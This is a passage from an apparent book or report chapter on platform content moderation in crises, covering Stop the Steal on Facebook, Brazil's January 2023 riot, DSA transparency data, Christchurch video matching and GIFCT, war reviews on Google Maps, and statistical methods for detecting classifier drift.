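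The end of one measure looks like a good candidate for explaining the December increase. Facebook normally reduced the reach of pages and groups that repeatedly posted misinformation, but not of ordinary users, who started 89% of the widely shared false posts. From November 5 to December 3, it also demoted users who were repeat offenders. Posts by users then drove most of the December increase. The timing fits, but proportional demotion also ended on December 3, and several other measures ended within a week or so.

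Facebook could have tested each measure separately by exempting a random sample of users from it and comparing what they saw with what everyone else saw. González-Bailón and colleagues doubt that anyone could run such a trial on the whole package, since Facebook was reacting to events as they happened. A trial of a single demotion rule should be feasible, because Facebook can apply the rule to some users' feeds and not to others. Caps on invitations are harder to test this way, because users who are not exempt can still join groups that grew through exempt users' invitations.

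### How Facebook missed Stop the Steal as a movement

The first "Stop the Steal" group on Facebook appeared around election night and lasted less than a day. Within 22 hours and 23 minutes it had 361,292 members, who had written more than 200,000 comments. Facebook removed it over calls for violence, as a one-off decision "in the spirit of" its policies. Copies soon followed, and by the end of November there had been 321 such groups. Facebook had acted against 43 of them.

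An internal Facebook report, which BuzzFeed News published in full, explains why the remaining groups stayed up. Staff reviewed each group separately and could remove it only after it had enough violations. Most individual posts and comments didn't break any rule, even when they appeared alongside hate and threats.

Two problems can produce this result. The first is that a classifier may be unsure about each post. If it gave each of the first group's 7,334 posts a 10% chance of inciting violence, and its scores were accurate, no post would come near the threshold for removal, yet the group would contain more than 700 violations. Adding up the scores would identify such a group, and Facebook built tools that combined signals in this way.

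The other problem is that the rules allow many of the posts. An invitation to a rally is harmless in most groups, and improving the classifier won't make it a violation. Whether it is dangerous depends on who is inviting whom, which a reviewer can't tell from one post.

Facebook had information about who was inviting whom to the Stop the Steal groups. Two thirds of members joined through invitations, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them were administrators of other Stop the Steal groups. This looks organised, but there was also a lot of ordinary enthusiasm, since a third of members joined without an invitation and most inviters asked fewer than ten people. Limits on invitations slowed the groups' growth only somewhat.

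The groups were clearly more violent in tone than others. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, nearly 43% of these groups contained at least five pieces of content that Facebook classed as incitement, compared with 0.89% of all political and social-issue groups. Some of this gap must come from size, since a group with thousands of comments reaches five much sooner than a group with fifty. The internal report found smaller differences between individuals. Members of the network that spread the slogan posted 31% more incitement than the community around them, and its best-connected members posted 98% more.

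According to the report, it was impossible at the time to tell a coordinated campaign from frightened and confused people who deserved sympathy. Brian Fishman, who was responsible for Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, gave this some support when he told the January 6th Committee that a ban on claims of a stolen election would have silenced a large part of the political right.

But Facebook could have acted without such a ban. It already had a rule against "violence-inducing conspiracy networks", which it had written that year and used against QAnon, but it chose not to apply the rule to Stop the Steal. Fishman had pressed for tougher action because many of the groups' members also belonged to militia pages that Facebook had removed. A lack of hindsight therefore explains Facebook's inaction in the first few days better than its inaction over the next two months. Facebook told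 BuzzFeed News that the report was the work of one team and not definitive.

In January, Facebook tried to treat a movement as a whole. When members of a removed group flocked to another one, it restricted the new group's features, which helped keep a successor movement, the Patriot Party, from growing as large as Stop the Steal. The internal report attributes this to lessons from Stop the Steal, but the Patriot Party may also have been less popular. Only 1.1% of the members of removed Stop the Steal groups joined one of the Patriot Party groups that Facebook acted against.

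### A call to besiege Brazil's Congress

Two years later in Brazil, a single post did break the rules, and reviewers missed it. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had narrowly beaten President Jair Bolsonaro in October 2022, and many of Bolsonaro's supporters refused to accept the result. On January 3, 2023, two days after Lula took office, someone posted a Facebook video in which a Brazilian general told people to "hit the streets" and go to Congress and the Supreme Court. The caption called for a siege of Congress as "the last alternative", according to Meta's *Video of Brazilian General's Speech*. The video then showed a fire in the square in Brasília where the presidential offices, Congress and the court stand. Text over the image, according to The Brazilian Report, urged people to come to the city and storm it, which rioters did on January 8.

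Meta's reviewers looked at the post repeatedly and left it up each time. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's original decision in *Brazilian general's speech* (June 2023).

Repeated review is a strong safeguard only if reviewers make mistakes independently. If each of them missed one such post in five, three in a row would all miss it less than 1% of the time. But reviewers who share the same instructions and gaps in knowledge will tend to make the same mistake, so adding more of them helps little. In this case, they may have taken the general's words for an ordinary call to protest. To see that the words meant more, they had to connect the speech with the caption, the fire and two months of agitation against the election result. A specialist in Brazilian politics would probably have made that connection immediately.

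A single case can't show how often reviewers missed such calls, and Meta couldn't cite a general measure of success. The Board acknowledged that Meta had taken several steps to reduce risks during and after the election, but asked it to develop a framework for evaluating those steps and to publish its metrics. It also wanted Meta to make clear that it runs other election protocols besides the Crisis Policy Protocol.

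### Eight platforms and the 2024 European election

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, should make such evaluations easier. Since September 2023 it has required large platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database for each moderation decision in the EU. The European Parliament election of June 6–9, 2024 was this system's first big electoral test.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion of these statements from eight platforms between March and October 2024. They looked for changes in how many decisions each platform made and how long it took to make them. For each period they separated the underlying trend from random fluctuation and calculated

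$$\text{trend strength} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{residuals})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{trend} + \text{residuals})}$$

which is close to 1 when a steady trend accounts for most of the movement and close to 0 when the numbers jump around. On six of the eight platforms, the number of decisions grew faster in the five weeks after the vote than before it, but the changes were modest. The researchers found no major shift before, during or after the election. They also checked whether platforms had waited until the autumn to deal with posts from the election period, and found no sign of that.

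LinkedIn was the one apparent exception. On September 11 it acted against a burst of comments, posted about 45 days earlier, that it labelled election misinformation. Tessa and colleagues date the comments to mid-July, between the parliamentary vote and the election of the Commission's president on July 18. But 45 days before September 11 is July 28, after both votes, so the comments may have been about another election.

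Several other changes in the data coincided with world events. The researchers suggest, for example, that a worldwide computer outage on July 19 led to more posting and so to more moderation. That may be right, but some major event happens on most days, so one could be found to explain a change on almost any date.

The platforms' systems may have been able to cope. If most people keep posting what they always post, an election doesn't have to change the number of removals much, and stable figures are good news. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the risk assessments the platforms gave regulators, in which several described extra monitoring, special teams or new automated tools for the election. Some of those measures would probably have changed the figures.

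Alternatively, the platforms may have done less than they said. Outside monitors found that foreign influence campaigns and false stories about electoral fraud continued to spread on major platforms. But moderation is always incomplete, so these findings don't show that it stayed the same.

The most convincing explanation is that extra election moderation on a large platform would be too small to see in the database. TikTok alone submitted 646 million statements in eight months, or about 2.6 million a day. Removing 10,000 more election posts every day would have raised its total by only 0.4%. LinkedIn submitted only about 1,200 statements a day, the fewest of the eight platforms, so a much smaller increase would stand out. That may be why the only visible burst was on LinkedIn, even though it says its users have little interest in politics.

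Better labels would solve this problem by letting researchers count election-related decisions separately, but the platforms mostly don't provide them. On average, they put about 41% of decisions in a catch-all category for content outside the "scope" of their service, almost as large a share as when the database opened. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn left every optional field empty. Some entries are plainly wrong. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 entries in one day for content it had supposedly moderated before anyone posted it. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions, all with zero delay.

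Even perfect labels would leave out much of what Facebook did in 2020. When a platform stops recommending new groups or caps invitations, it makes no decision about any particular post, so it may have nothing to submit. It could therefore do a lot to slow the spread of false claims without changing its daily totals.

A mass removal of posts like YouTube's in the spring of 2020 is unlikely given these figures. If a platform had doubled its removals around the vote, the totals should have shown it. It is unclear whether the eight platforms were well prepared or idle. Researchers studying the US midterms of November 2026 have less data, because no federal law requires platforms to report each decision in this way.

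### What EU law provides for a crisis

The Digital Services Act also has two provisions for emergencies. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. On the recommendation of the board of national regulators, the European Commission can then require very large platforms to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take measures against it and report back. The platform chooses the measures, which can last up to three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three more.

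Under Article 48, the Commission can encourage platforms to draw up voluntary protocols before a crisis. A protocol may commit platforms to displaying official information prominently, naming a contact for the authorities and moving staff to where they are needed. It must state what would activate it and how long measures may last, and platforms must report publicly afterwards on what they did. Neither Facebook's 2020 measures nor the lower thresholds of 2023 had public rules of this sort.

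The Commission had not used Article 36 by the time of the 2024 election, for which it relied on guidelines published that spring. An ordinary election wouldn't meet the conditions, because a vote held every five years isn't extraordinary. An attempt to stop a transfer of power by force, as in Washington or Brasília, would be a much stronger case. But the Commission could act only after the regulators recommended it, and the first Stop the Steal group gained more than 360,000 members in under a day. The power is therefore better suited to the weeks after such an event than to its first hours. It would at least oblige a platform to tell the Commission which measures it had taken, information that Meta withheld even from the academics it was working with.

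## New accounts, altered copies and users who change platform

When Meta finally dealt with the page behind the fake Haifa video, it judged the people running the page rather than the footage. Platforms judge ordinary accounts this way too. People who plan to break the rules expect to lose accounts and keep opening new ones, so a platform has reason to distrust an account that is only a few days old. It also has reason to distrust one that posts constantly or mostly contacts strangers. Platforms can check for these signs without anyone having to understand a post, which makes the checks attractive in the first hours of a crisis.

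A crisis also makes honest people behave this way. Suppose a woman in Kharkiv opens her first Twitter account on the day of an invasion to find out which roads are safe. She posts every few minutes and replies to journalists and aid groups who don't know her. By these measures she looks like a spammer, and real spammers are joining the same week.

### New Twitter accounts during a war and an election

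Pierri, Luceri and colleagues (2022), in *How does Twitter account moderation work?*, collected tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and about that year's French presidential election. On May 23, 2022, they checked which of the accounts Twitter had suspended. The last row below is their totals minus their figures for new accounts.

| 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | French election |
|---|---|---|
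| Tweets collected | February 22 to April 28 | April 3 to May 15 |
| Number of tweets | 230 million | 40 million |
| Number of accounts | 15 million | 2.8 million |
| Accounts opened during the period | 863,017 | 80,623 |
| New accounts that Twitter suspended | 121,548 (14%) | 7,073 (9%) |
| Older accounts that Twitter suspended | 167,175 (1.2%) | 17,732 (0.7%) |

The number of new accounts peaked around the day of the invasion and then declined. In the French data, the accounts that Twitter later suspended tended to have opened a few days before each of the two rounds of voting, as if timed to them. But new accounts also peaked in both datasets around April 26, when news broke of Elon Musk's deal to buy Twitter. A burst of new accounts is therefore weak evidence that anyone is trying to manipulate a war or an election.

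In the Ukraine data, Twitter was about 12 times as likely to suspend a new account as an older one, but account age alone would have been a very poor rule for suspension. Suspending every account opened during the period would have caught 42% of the accounts Twitter actually suspended, and those would have made up only 14% of the accounts suspended under the rule.

Posting rate has a similar weakness. Suspended accounts tweeted more often than active ones, but new accounts in general were hyperactive. Contacts don't separate the groups cleanly either. Suspended accounts sent many replies, mostly to legitimate users, and Pierri and colleagues report that only the newer legitimate users tended to interact with them. A system that judged people by their contacts would therefore penalize honest newcomers in particular.

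New accounts that stayed up did gain more followers than those that Twitter suspended, even when the researchers compared accounts with similar lifespans. But gaining followers takes time, so this measure wouldn't have helped the woman in Kharkiv on her first day.

### What suspensions reveal about abuse

The researchers estimated that half of the new accounts Twitter suspended lasted no more than a day. Twitter doesn't publish suspension times, so they used the last time each account appeared in their data. An account that tweeted about the war once, on the day it was created, could therefore count as having lasted a day even if Twitter suspended it in May. About a fifth of the suspended accounts had only one tweet in the data, so Twitter may have been slower than estimated.

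Twitter doesn't give its reasons for suspensions. Many of the suspended accounts in the Ukraine data were promoting cryptocurrencies, with hashtags such as #babydoge. Two annotators read 800 posts without knowing which accounts Twitter had suspended. They found more spam and more harmful language in posts from the suspended accounts, and the new accounts among these were especially prone to spam. At least some of the wave of suspicious accounts probably came from ordinary spammers who wanted a large audience and didn't care who won the war.

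The researchers suspect that Twitter uses an account's age to decide whom to suspend. If so, new accounts are suspended more often partly because Twitter is stricter with them, and the twelvefold difference exaggerates how much more abusive they are. A classifier trained on these suspensions would learn to be even stricter with new accounts. In the data, a wrongly suspended newcomer also counts as an abuser, and an abuser whom Twitter never noticed counts as a legitimate user. To measure either mistake, Twitter would have to draw a random sample of new accounts and have people judge them without seeing their age.

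The data is also incomplete for the first week of the invasion, when it would have been especially useful. The collection kept hitting Twitter's limit on how many tweets researchers could collect, about four million a day.

### Pandemic fraud that rarely mentioned the pandemic

New websites present the same difficulty as new accounts. *Scam Pandemic* (Bitaab, Cho and colleagues, 2021) studied phishing, in which fake websites trick people into handing over passwords or card numbers. It found that people registered an average of 155 web addresses a day with names related to Covid-19 before March 2020, and 7,453 a day in March and April. Only 0.22% of the addresses were on phishing blacklists, and only 0.16% were on a list of sites known to be harmless.

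Bitaab and colleagues conclude that many of the others were scams of a different kind, such as fake shops. Some certainly were, but more than 99% of the addresses were on neither list, and being unlisted is not evidence that an address was a scam or that it was safe. Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, found that 70% of the active sites with visible content offered something useful, such as health information or products. They also found malicious sites, but a filter that blocked every new address containing "covid" would have blocked many legitimate sites.

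It would also have missed almost all the phishing in the best data available. Bitaab and colleagues counted visits by likely victims to phishing sites, with help from a large financial company whose customers are a common target. Visits were 2.2 times February's level in March and 1.7 times February's level in April. Yet only 0.51% of the phishing sites had any content about the pandemic, and only 0.02% of the phishing emails mentioned it in their title or text.

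The number of phishing addresses hardly rose either. Most of the increase in victims came from an old method that kept its old themes. It reached more people because they were doing more online and criminals were sending more spam. A classifier could have kept the same recall while the number of victims doubled. Retraining it on pandemic vocabulary would have helped this company's customers very little.

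A few criminals gave their phishing sites a pandemic theme. One site posed as a charity collecting for the US public health agency's coronavirus response and stole donors' passwords and card numbers. Others imitated the tax authority to target people anxious about their stimulus payments. These sites still relied on getting people to enter sensitive information into a fake form, so a defence that examines the form might catch them.

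Fake shops selling masks are harder for phishing defences to catch, because a shop can take the money and send nothing, without imitating a bank or asking for a password. US consumers reported 54,813 pandemic-related scams, with losses of $40 million, and online shopping scams were the most common kind. Fake shops are an old method, although Bitaab and colleagues write of novel attacks. Their examples mostly show new themes and a shift towards a kind of fraud that phishing blacklists don't cover.

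User reports of phishing rose late. Customers reported only about 6% more phishing emails to the company in March than in February, although the number of victims had more than doubled. Reports jumped to 2.6 times February's level in April, when the number of victims was already falling. All this evidence comes from one company, and criminals who impersonate a bank have little need to mention a virus, so pandemic themes may have been more common elsewhere.

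### Eight hundred versions of the Christchurch video

Matching doesn't depend on who posts something, so opening a new account doesn't help an abuser avoid detection if the platform already has a fingerprint of the video. But changing the video can prevent a match, and people often change it without meaning to.

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook quickly reviewed reports of recently ended broadcasts only when users reported them for suicide, and this user had chosen another reason. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and by then a user on 8chan, a fringe message board, had posted a link to a copy.

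Facebook added the video to its matching bank. Rosen reports in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that in the first 24 hours the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had already appeared. Of the copies it found, Facebook therefore stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. The share of all copies would be lower, because the total also includes an unknown number that Facebook never found.

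The 300,000 got through largely because there were so many versions of the video, more than 800 of them visually distinct by Facebook's count. A group of people kept editing it to defeat the matching, but many others altered it by accident, for example by filming a television or recording their screen. News sites cut it to fit their own formats. Facebook had to find each version that the existing fingerprints didn't match and add it to the bank separately. If that explains all the late removals, an average of about 375 copies of each version appeared before Facebook added it. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which can stay the same when the picture changes.

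Facebook's classifiers should have been a backup, but they didn't flag the original broadcast. Rosen explains that there were very few similar videos to train them on. The footage also resembled video games, which people stream in huge numbers. A classifier sensitive enough to catch the attack might have sent reviewers thousands of game streams, and the reviewers could have missed the next real attack among them.

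Facebook made matching much easier by banning every copy of the Christchurch video, including excerpts in news reports and posts condemning the attack, so its software did not have to distinguish between reasons for sharing it. Meta started with the same kind of ban on the hostage videos of October 2023 but had to relax it as families began to share them. No comparable reason emerged for sharing the Christchurch video, although the ban did remove posts by people denouncing the killings.

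### Sharing fingerprints between companies

People also uploaded copies of the video to YouTube, as often as once a second, according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*. Facebook shared its 800 versions through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a matching bank for its members. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the forum in 2017. Two months after the attack, 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies signed the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content online.

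GIFCT also wrote an incident protocol. If an attacker's own video of a killing was spreading or was bound to spread, GIFCT would alert all its members and let them add the video's fingerprints to the shared bank. Each company would still decide what to remove under its own rules.

In May 2022, a gunman who had copied much of the Christchurch attacker's plan killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He streamed the attack on Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes of the first shots. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022) reports that no more than 28 people had watched, but millions later saw copies elsewhere. GIFCT activated its protocol about two hours after the attack, and its members added about 870 distinct items to the bank over roughly the next day, including 130 videos, according to its *Incident Response* (2022). Meta automatically removed about a million pieces of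 content related to the shooting, according to a New York attorney general's investigation covered by BuzzFeed News.

The number of videos found depends on how many versions people made and how hard the companies looked for them, and GIFCT says it doesn't show how far the content spread. The difference between these 130 videos and the 800 from Christchurch is therefore weak evidence that the protocol worked. Some experts told Ofcom that the shared bank and the protocol had significantly reduced the spread of such material on members' platforms. Ofcom was more doubtful, because GIFCT also activated the protocol after a shooting in Memphis that September, and the Memphis footage spread much less. Since the protocol was active both times, it can't explain that difference, but either video might have spread much further without it.

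The protocol had limits after the Buffalo attack, when people on large platforms posted links to copies on smaller sites that didn't belong to GIFCT. Facebook told Ofcom that people there mainly shared links rather than the footage itself. GIFCT's shared bank couldn't yet match links or PDF files, so it covered neither the links nor the attacker's manifesto in its original form. Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that alerts platforms whether or not they belong to GIFCT, had found 105 copies of the video and manifesto on 26 services by May 19. The Christchurch Call has since partnered with ROOST, which develops safety tools, to provide smaller services with AI tools.

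Members didn't all apply the same rule, either. Fortune (2022) reported that Twitter first said people who shared the footage to condemn it might not be breaking its rules, then announced later the same day that it was removing the videos. Such differences can be useful because, as Ofcom points out, a mistake in a shared bank can spread to every company that uses it. If a reviewer wrongly adds news footage, as one at Meta did with a political cartoon, a company that checks the entry against its own rules may catch the error.

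GIFCT replaced the protocol in 2025 with a similar one for content produced by attackers. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 11 activations between December 2025 and October 2026. The two procedures it replaced were also activated 11 times, but over more than five years. Attackers may be recording themselves more often, or GIFCT may have become quicker to act. The amount of content also varies so much between incidents that a company that planned for a typical one would be badly unprepared for a large one. Members added about four distinct items after an attack in Schongau, Germany (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026), and about 110 after one on a San Diego mosque (GIFCT, 2026). After an attack in Moscow Oblast they added about 6,681 (GIFCT, 2025), nearly eight times as many as after Buffalo.

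### War news in restaurant reviews

The Buffalo video moved to smaller sites partly because the large ones were blocking it. Legitimate speech can also move to an unexpected place if a government blocks the usual one. Within days of invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia blocked Twitter, Facebook and the BBC. On February 28, an account apparently linked to the hacker group Anonymous suggested telling Russians about the war in Google Maps reviews of their restaurants.

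For *Reviewing War*, Moreno, Pastrana and colleagues (2023) collected 2.2 million Google Maps reviews of places in Russia and posts from Tripadvisor's travel forums on Russia and Ukraine. Some people used these services to describe the killing of civilians or explain how to reach the BBC. Others offered refugees free transport and rooms, including a bus from Lviv for women and children. Both sides also posted propaganda, and there was plenty of abuse. One message, calling Russians murderers and telling readers not to buy "their rotten food", appeared in 52 reviews.

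A review site has little reason to write rules for war reporting. Google treated the messages as "off-topic" content, which its rules already prohibited. That label is hard to dispute for a restaurant review about shelling, but the rule is meant to keep reviews useful to diners, and it applies regardless of whether a message is true or its readers have any other source of news. The messages also looked like spam, because most of the repeated ones on Google Maps came from individual users pasting the same text under many businesses.

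Google then stopped accepting new reviews of any place in Russia, Ukraine or Belarus. This was quick and needed few moderators, but it also blocked ordinary reviews. In May the researchers were still seeing only about eight new reviews a day. A narrower filter might have held back the war messages and let ordinary reviews through. The researchers' list of weighted keywords found 86% of the war messages in a test on Google Maps reviews, with a precision of 99%. They wrote the list after reading most of the early messages, so Google couldn't have had one that good on the first day, but it could perhaps have used such a filter within a week or two.

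Tripadvisor also stopped reviews for some places, but it told people to discuss the war in its travel forums instead. This preserved the travel advice and offers of help but gave its moderators more work. They removed 102 posts for harassment, 89 for hate speech or inappropriate language, and 147 for being off-topic. Half of the removed posts and threads whose timing the researchers could measure had stayed up for more than two days. The approach was manageable partly because the forums were small, with about 7,300 posts over the dataset's 16 months, so Tripadvisor had far less to check than Google did.

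The study can't show how many Russians the campaign reached, because neither service publishes view counts for reviews or posts. It also can't show how large the campaign was. Moreno and colleagues found nearly 200 war-related reviews on Google Maps in the first week of March, but they began collecting on March 4, when Google was already deleting such reviews.

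## Detecting that a system has drifted and correcting it with few labels

Google's deletions hid the size of the restaurant-review campaign from outside researchers. A platform can see all of its own data, but during a shock it can still misjudge how well its classifiers are working. Most of its routine figures cover only posts that a classifier flagged or a user reported, so they leave out whatever both missed.

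### Why routine figures mislead

Removal counts depend on both the volume of content and the system's accuracy, and appeals come from a small, self-selected group of users. Appeals also don't capture violations that stayed up, since nobody appeals against those.

User reports could reveal some of the violating content that a system misses. But *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that the prevalence of such content on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. One reason is that some people want to see the forbidden content, so they don't report it.

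Reviewers mostly see what the classifier flagged, so their verdicts can miss drift even though they look more trustworthy. The share of flags they find correct can stay level while mistakes multiply, as it did in the hypothetical surge with news footage.

### What 1,000 random posts can show

The way around this is to audit a random sample. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 posts drawn from everything people posted that day, whatever the scores, and find that 10 break a rule. The best estimate of the base rate is 1%. A standard formula for the 95% range around an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ is

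$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

which gives roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. That is a wide range, but if the base rate jumps to 4%, a typical sample contains 40 violations and the range is 3.0% to 5.4%. One day's audit would therefore be enough to notice the jump in the invented surge. It would usually miss a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

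The same 1,000 labels can also be used to estimate the classifier's error rates. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would flag about five of the harmless posts in the sample. If news footage pushed the rate up to 2%, it would flag about 20, an increase that is easy to notice. Recall is much harder to measure because it depends only on the sample's ten violating posts. If the classifier flagged eight of them, its recall could be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

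In the invented example, the audit would take 7% of the 15,000 daily reviews. That is a lot of reviewer time to give up in an emergency, and it is why Facebook stopped its own sampling in 2020. Lykouris and Weng also object to reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labelling, because it can waste capacity and doesn't adapt to busy and quiet periods. They would instead prioritise a post for labelling when the system is too uncertain about that type of post to decide whether to keep or remove it, with at most one such post waiting at a time. This takes few reviews, but their model assumes that each type of post stays as harmful as it was. When a familiar phrase turns into an insult, the system misjudges it with high confidence, so only random sampling is sure to keep checking posts that use it.

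Pinterest gets more out of each label by sampling posts with many views or a high risk score more often. It then reduces each post's weight in proportion, so a post that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Using risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation where the risk scores became much less reliable, the estimate stayed accurate, but its margin of error grew by 63%. That accuracy is useful in a crisis, when the risk scores are in doubt.

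A language model does most of the labelling at Pinterest, at less than a tenth of the cost of people. Its mistakes matter a lot when violations are rare. If $\theta$ is the true prevalence and the model has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured prevalence is

$$m = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the violations the model finds are mistakes. The second formula corrects for this, but only if $r$ and $f$ are up to date. A war could easily change both, since the labelling model processes the same unfamiliar footage and slang as the classifier. Pinterest has people relabel a random part of each sample, and Dobi and colleagues treat any sudden rise as suspect until specialists have checked the posts that contributed most to it. The check takes time that a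 platform may not have, but without it the platform could lower a threshold because of a labelling error.

### Drift alarms and what they miss

An alarm can monitor the incoming posts, the classifier's scores or its errors. Monitoring posts means comparing, for instance, this week's words and topics with last month's. This needs no labels, so the alarm can go off within hours of an attack. But it would also go off during a football World Cup, and it doesn't show whether the classifier is accurate on the new topic. It misses cases where the right decision changes for identical files, as when hostages' families began sharing the videos that the captors had filmed.

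Monitoring the classifier's scores also takes little effort. In the invented example, the share of posts flagged rises from 1.3% on the normal day to 3.7% in the surge, and to 5.1% once the news footage arrives. That rise would trigger an alarm, but it wouldn't show how much came from extra violations and how much from extra mistakes. Posts that use a new code word and score low would barely change the share.

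Scores can also shift because someone has changed the classifier. Wu and Resnick (2024) were tracking toxic comments on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for *Calibrate-Extrapolate* when Google's Perspective tool began giving many comments much lower scores in May 2022. Anyone relying on the raw scores would have concluded that comments on all three platforms had suddenly become less toxic.

Monitoring errors comes closest to what a platform wants to know, but it requires true labels, and *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that these are costly. The random audit can supply them. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes a straightforward test, STEPD, that compares a recent window of results with the longer record. A similar comparison for the audit, with error rate $\hat e_0$ among $n_0$ earlier posts and $\hat e_1$ among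 $n_1$ recent ones, is

$$z = \frac{\hat e_1 - \hat e_0}{\sqrt{\hat e(1-\hat e)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_0}+\dfrac{1}{n_1}\right)}}$$

where $\hat e$ is the error rate for all the posts together. On the normal day the classifier gets about 0.7% of posts wrong, counting wrongful flags and misses, so a week of audits contains about 49 errors in 7,000 posts. On the first day of the surge with news footage it gets 2.7% wrong, or 27 in 1,000. The combined rate is 0.95% and $z$ is about 6. If the alarm goes off above 3, chance alone would trigger it roughly once in two years of daily tests, so this result is unmistakable.

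The outcome depends heavily on the size of the window. If the platform compares whole weeks instead, the first bad day is averaged with six normal ones. The recent week then has 69 errors in 7,000 against 49 in the week before, so $z$ is only about 1.9 and the alarm doesn't go off. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes how large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual ones. ADWIN, a popular method, avoids choosing a size in advance. It keeps adding results to one window and looks for a point that splits the window into two parts with clearly different averages. When it finds one, it signals drift and discards the older part. Because it tries so many splits, it requires a bigger difference at each of them.

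An alarm based on the overall error rate can also miss a failure in one language. Suppose a war affects a language that accounts for 2% of posts, so about 20 posts in the day's audit are in that language. If the classifier's error rate there jumps from 0.7% to 10%, the audit finds about nine errors instead of seven. The platform would have to sample that language separately to notice. But if it runs separate tests for, say, 500 combinations of language and policy, false alarms go from one every two years to one every day or two.

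More labels make gradual changes easier to detect. Pinterest collects 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area and can typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. By the same formula, with 1,000 evenly drawn labels a day and a base rate of 1%, it could reliably detect only relative changes of about 47% or more.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

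Once an audit shows that the base rate has changed, the platform can correct every score without retraining the classifier. The correction is easiest in odds, the probability that a post breaks the rule divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a post $x$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{violating}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{P(x\mid \text{violating})}{P(x\mid \text{harmless})}$$

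where $b$ is the base rate. If only $b$ changes, the second fraction stays the same, so the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{b_{\text{new}}/(1-b_{\text{new}})}{b_{\text{old}}/(1-b_{\text{old}})}$$

A post with a pre-war score of 50% has odds of 1. If the base rate of violations rises from 1% to 4%, the prior odds rise from 1/99 to 4/96, a factor of 4.125. The post's odds rise by the same factor, to 4.125, which is a probability of 80%. A platform that removes posts above 80% would now remove posts with pre-war scores as low as 49%. If the audit found 40 violations in 1,000 posts, sampling error means the corrected probability could be anywhere from 75% to 85%.

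*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a procedure, published by Saerens and others in 2002, that estimates the new base rate without any labels. It starts from the old base rate, corrects all the new scores, takes their average as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the original scores must be accurate probabilities for this procedure to find the true rate.

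An older shortcut applies the formula for measured prevalence to the classifier's own flags. In the plain surge, the classifier flags 3.68% of posts. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the formula gives $(0.0368-0.005)/(0.8-0.005)$, or 4.0%, which is the true prevalence.

All of this assumes that violating and harmless posts each look the way they did before, and that only their proportions have changed. Wars change both kinds of post. Harmless posts now include footage of wounded people, and violating posts include insults that nobody used a month ago.

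The result can be worse than no correction. Suppose the base rate stays at 1% but news footage raises the false positive rate to 2%. The classifier then flags 2.78% of posts. The shortcut still uses the old false positive rate, so it estimates a base rate of 2.9%. The platform would think that violations had nearly tripled, raise every score to match, and remove even more of the news footage that caused the error.

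Wu and Resnick compare this assumption with a rival one, that posts with a given score, such as 0.7, break the rule as often as they used to. The first assumption tends to exaggerate changes and the second to understate them. In their simulations with a weak classifier, choosing the wrong assumption produced an estimate of 24% when the truth was 60%, and 98% when the truth was 33%. With a strong classifier, the errors were about seven and three points. On real comments from late 2022, whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic depended on which assumption was used.

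In a war neither assumption is safe, because a score of 0.7 means less when half the posts with that score are news reports. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the new period to see what has stayed the same. A platform that does this can use the new labels to work out what each score now means. Spreading the labels across high and low scores reduces the number needed, and Wu and Resnick used about 1,150 comments per platform. Recalibrating the scores won't improve the classifier's ranking of posts, so the platform still needs retraining or a new prompt to handle new insults.

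### Adjusting after every outcome

A system can correct itself a little after each labelled post instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Conformal methods give a set of plausible answers rather than one. For a post, the set could be "violating", "harmless" or both, and a platform could send posts with both answers to a reviewer. The goal is for the set to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

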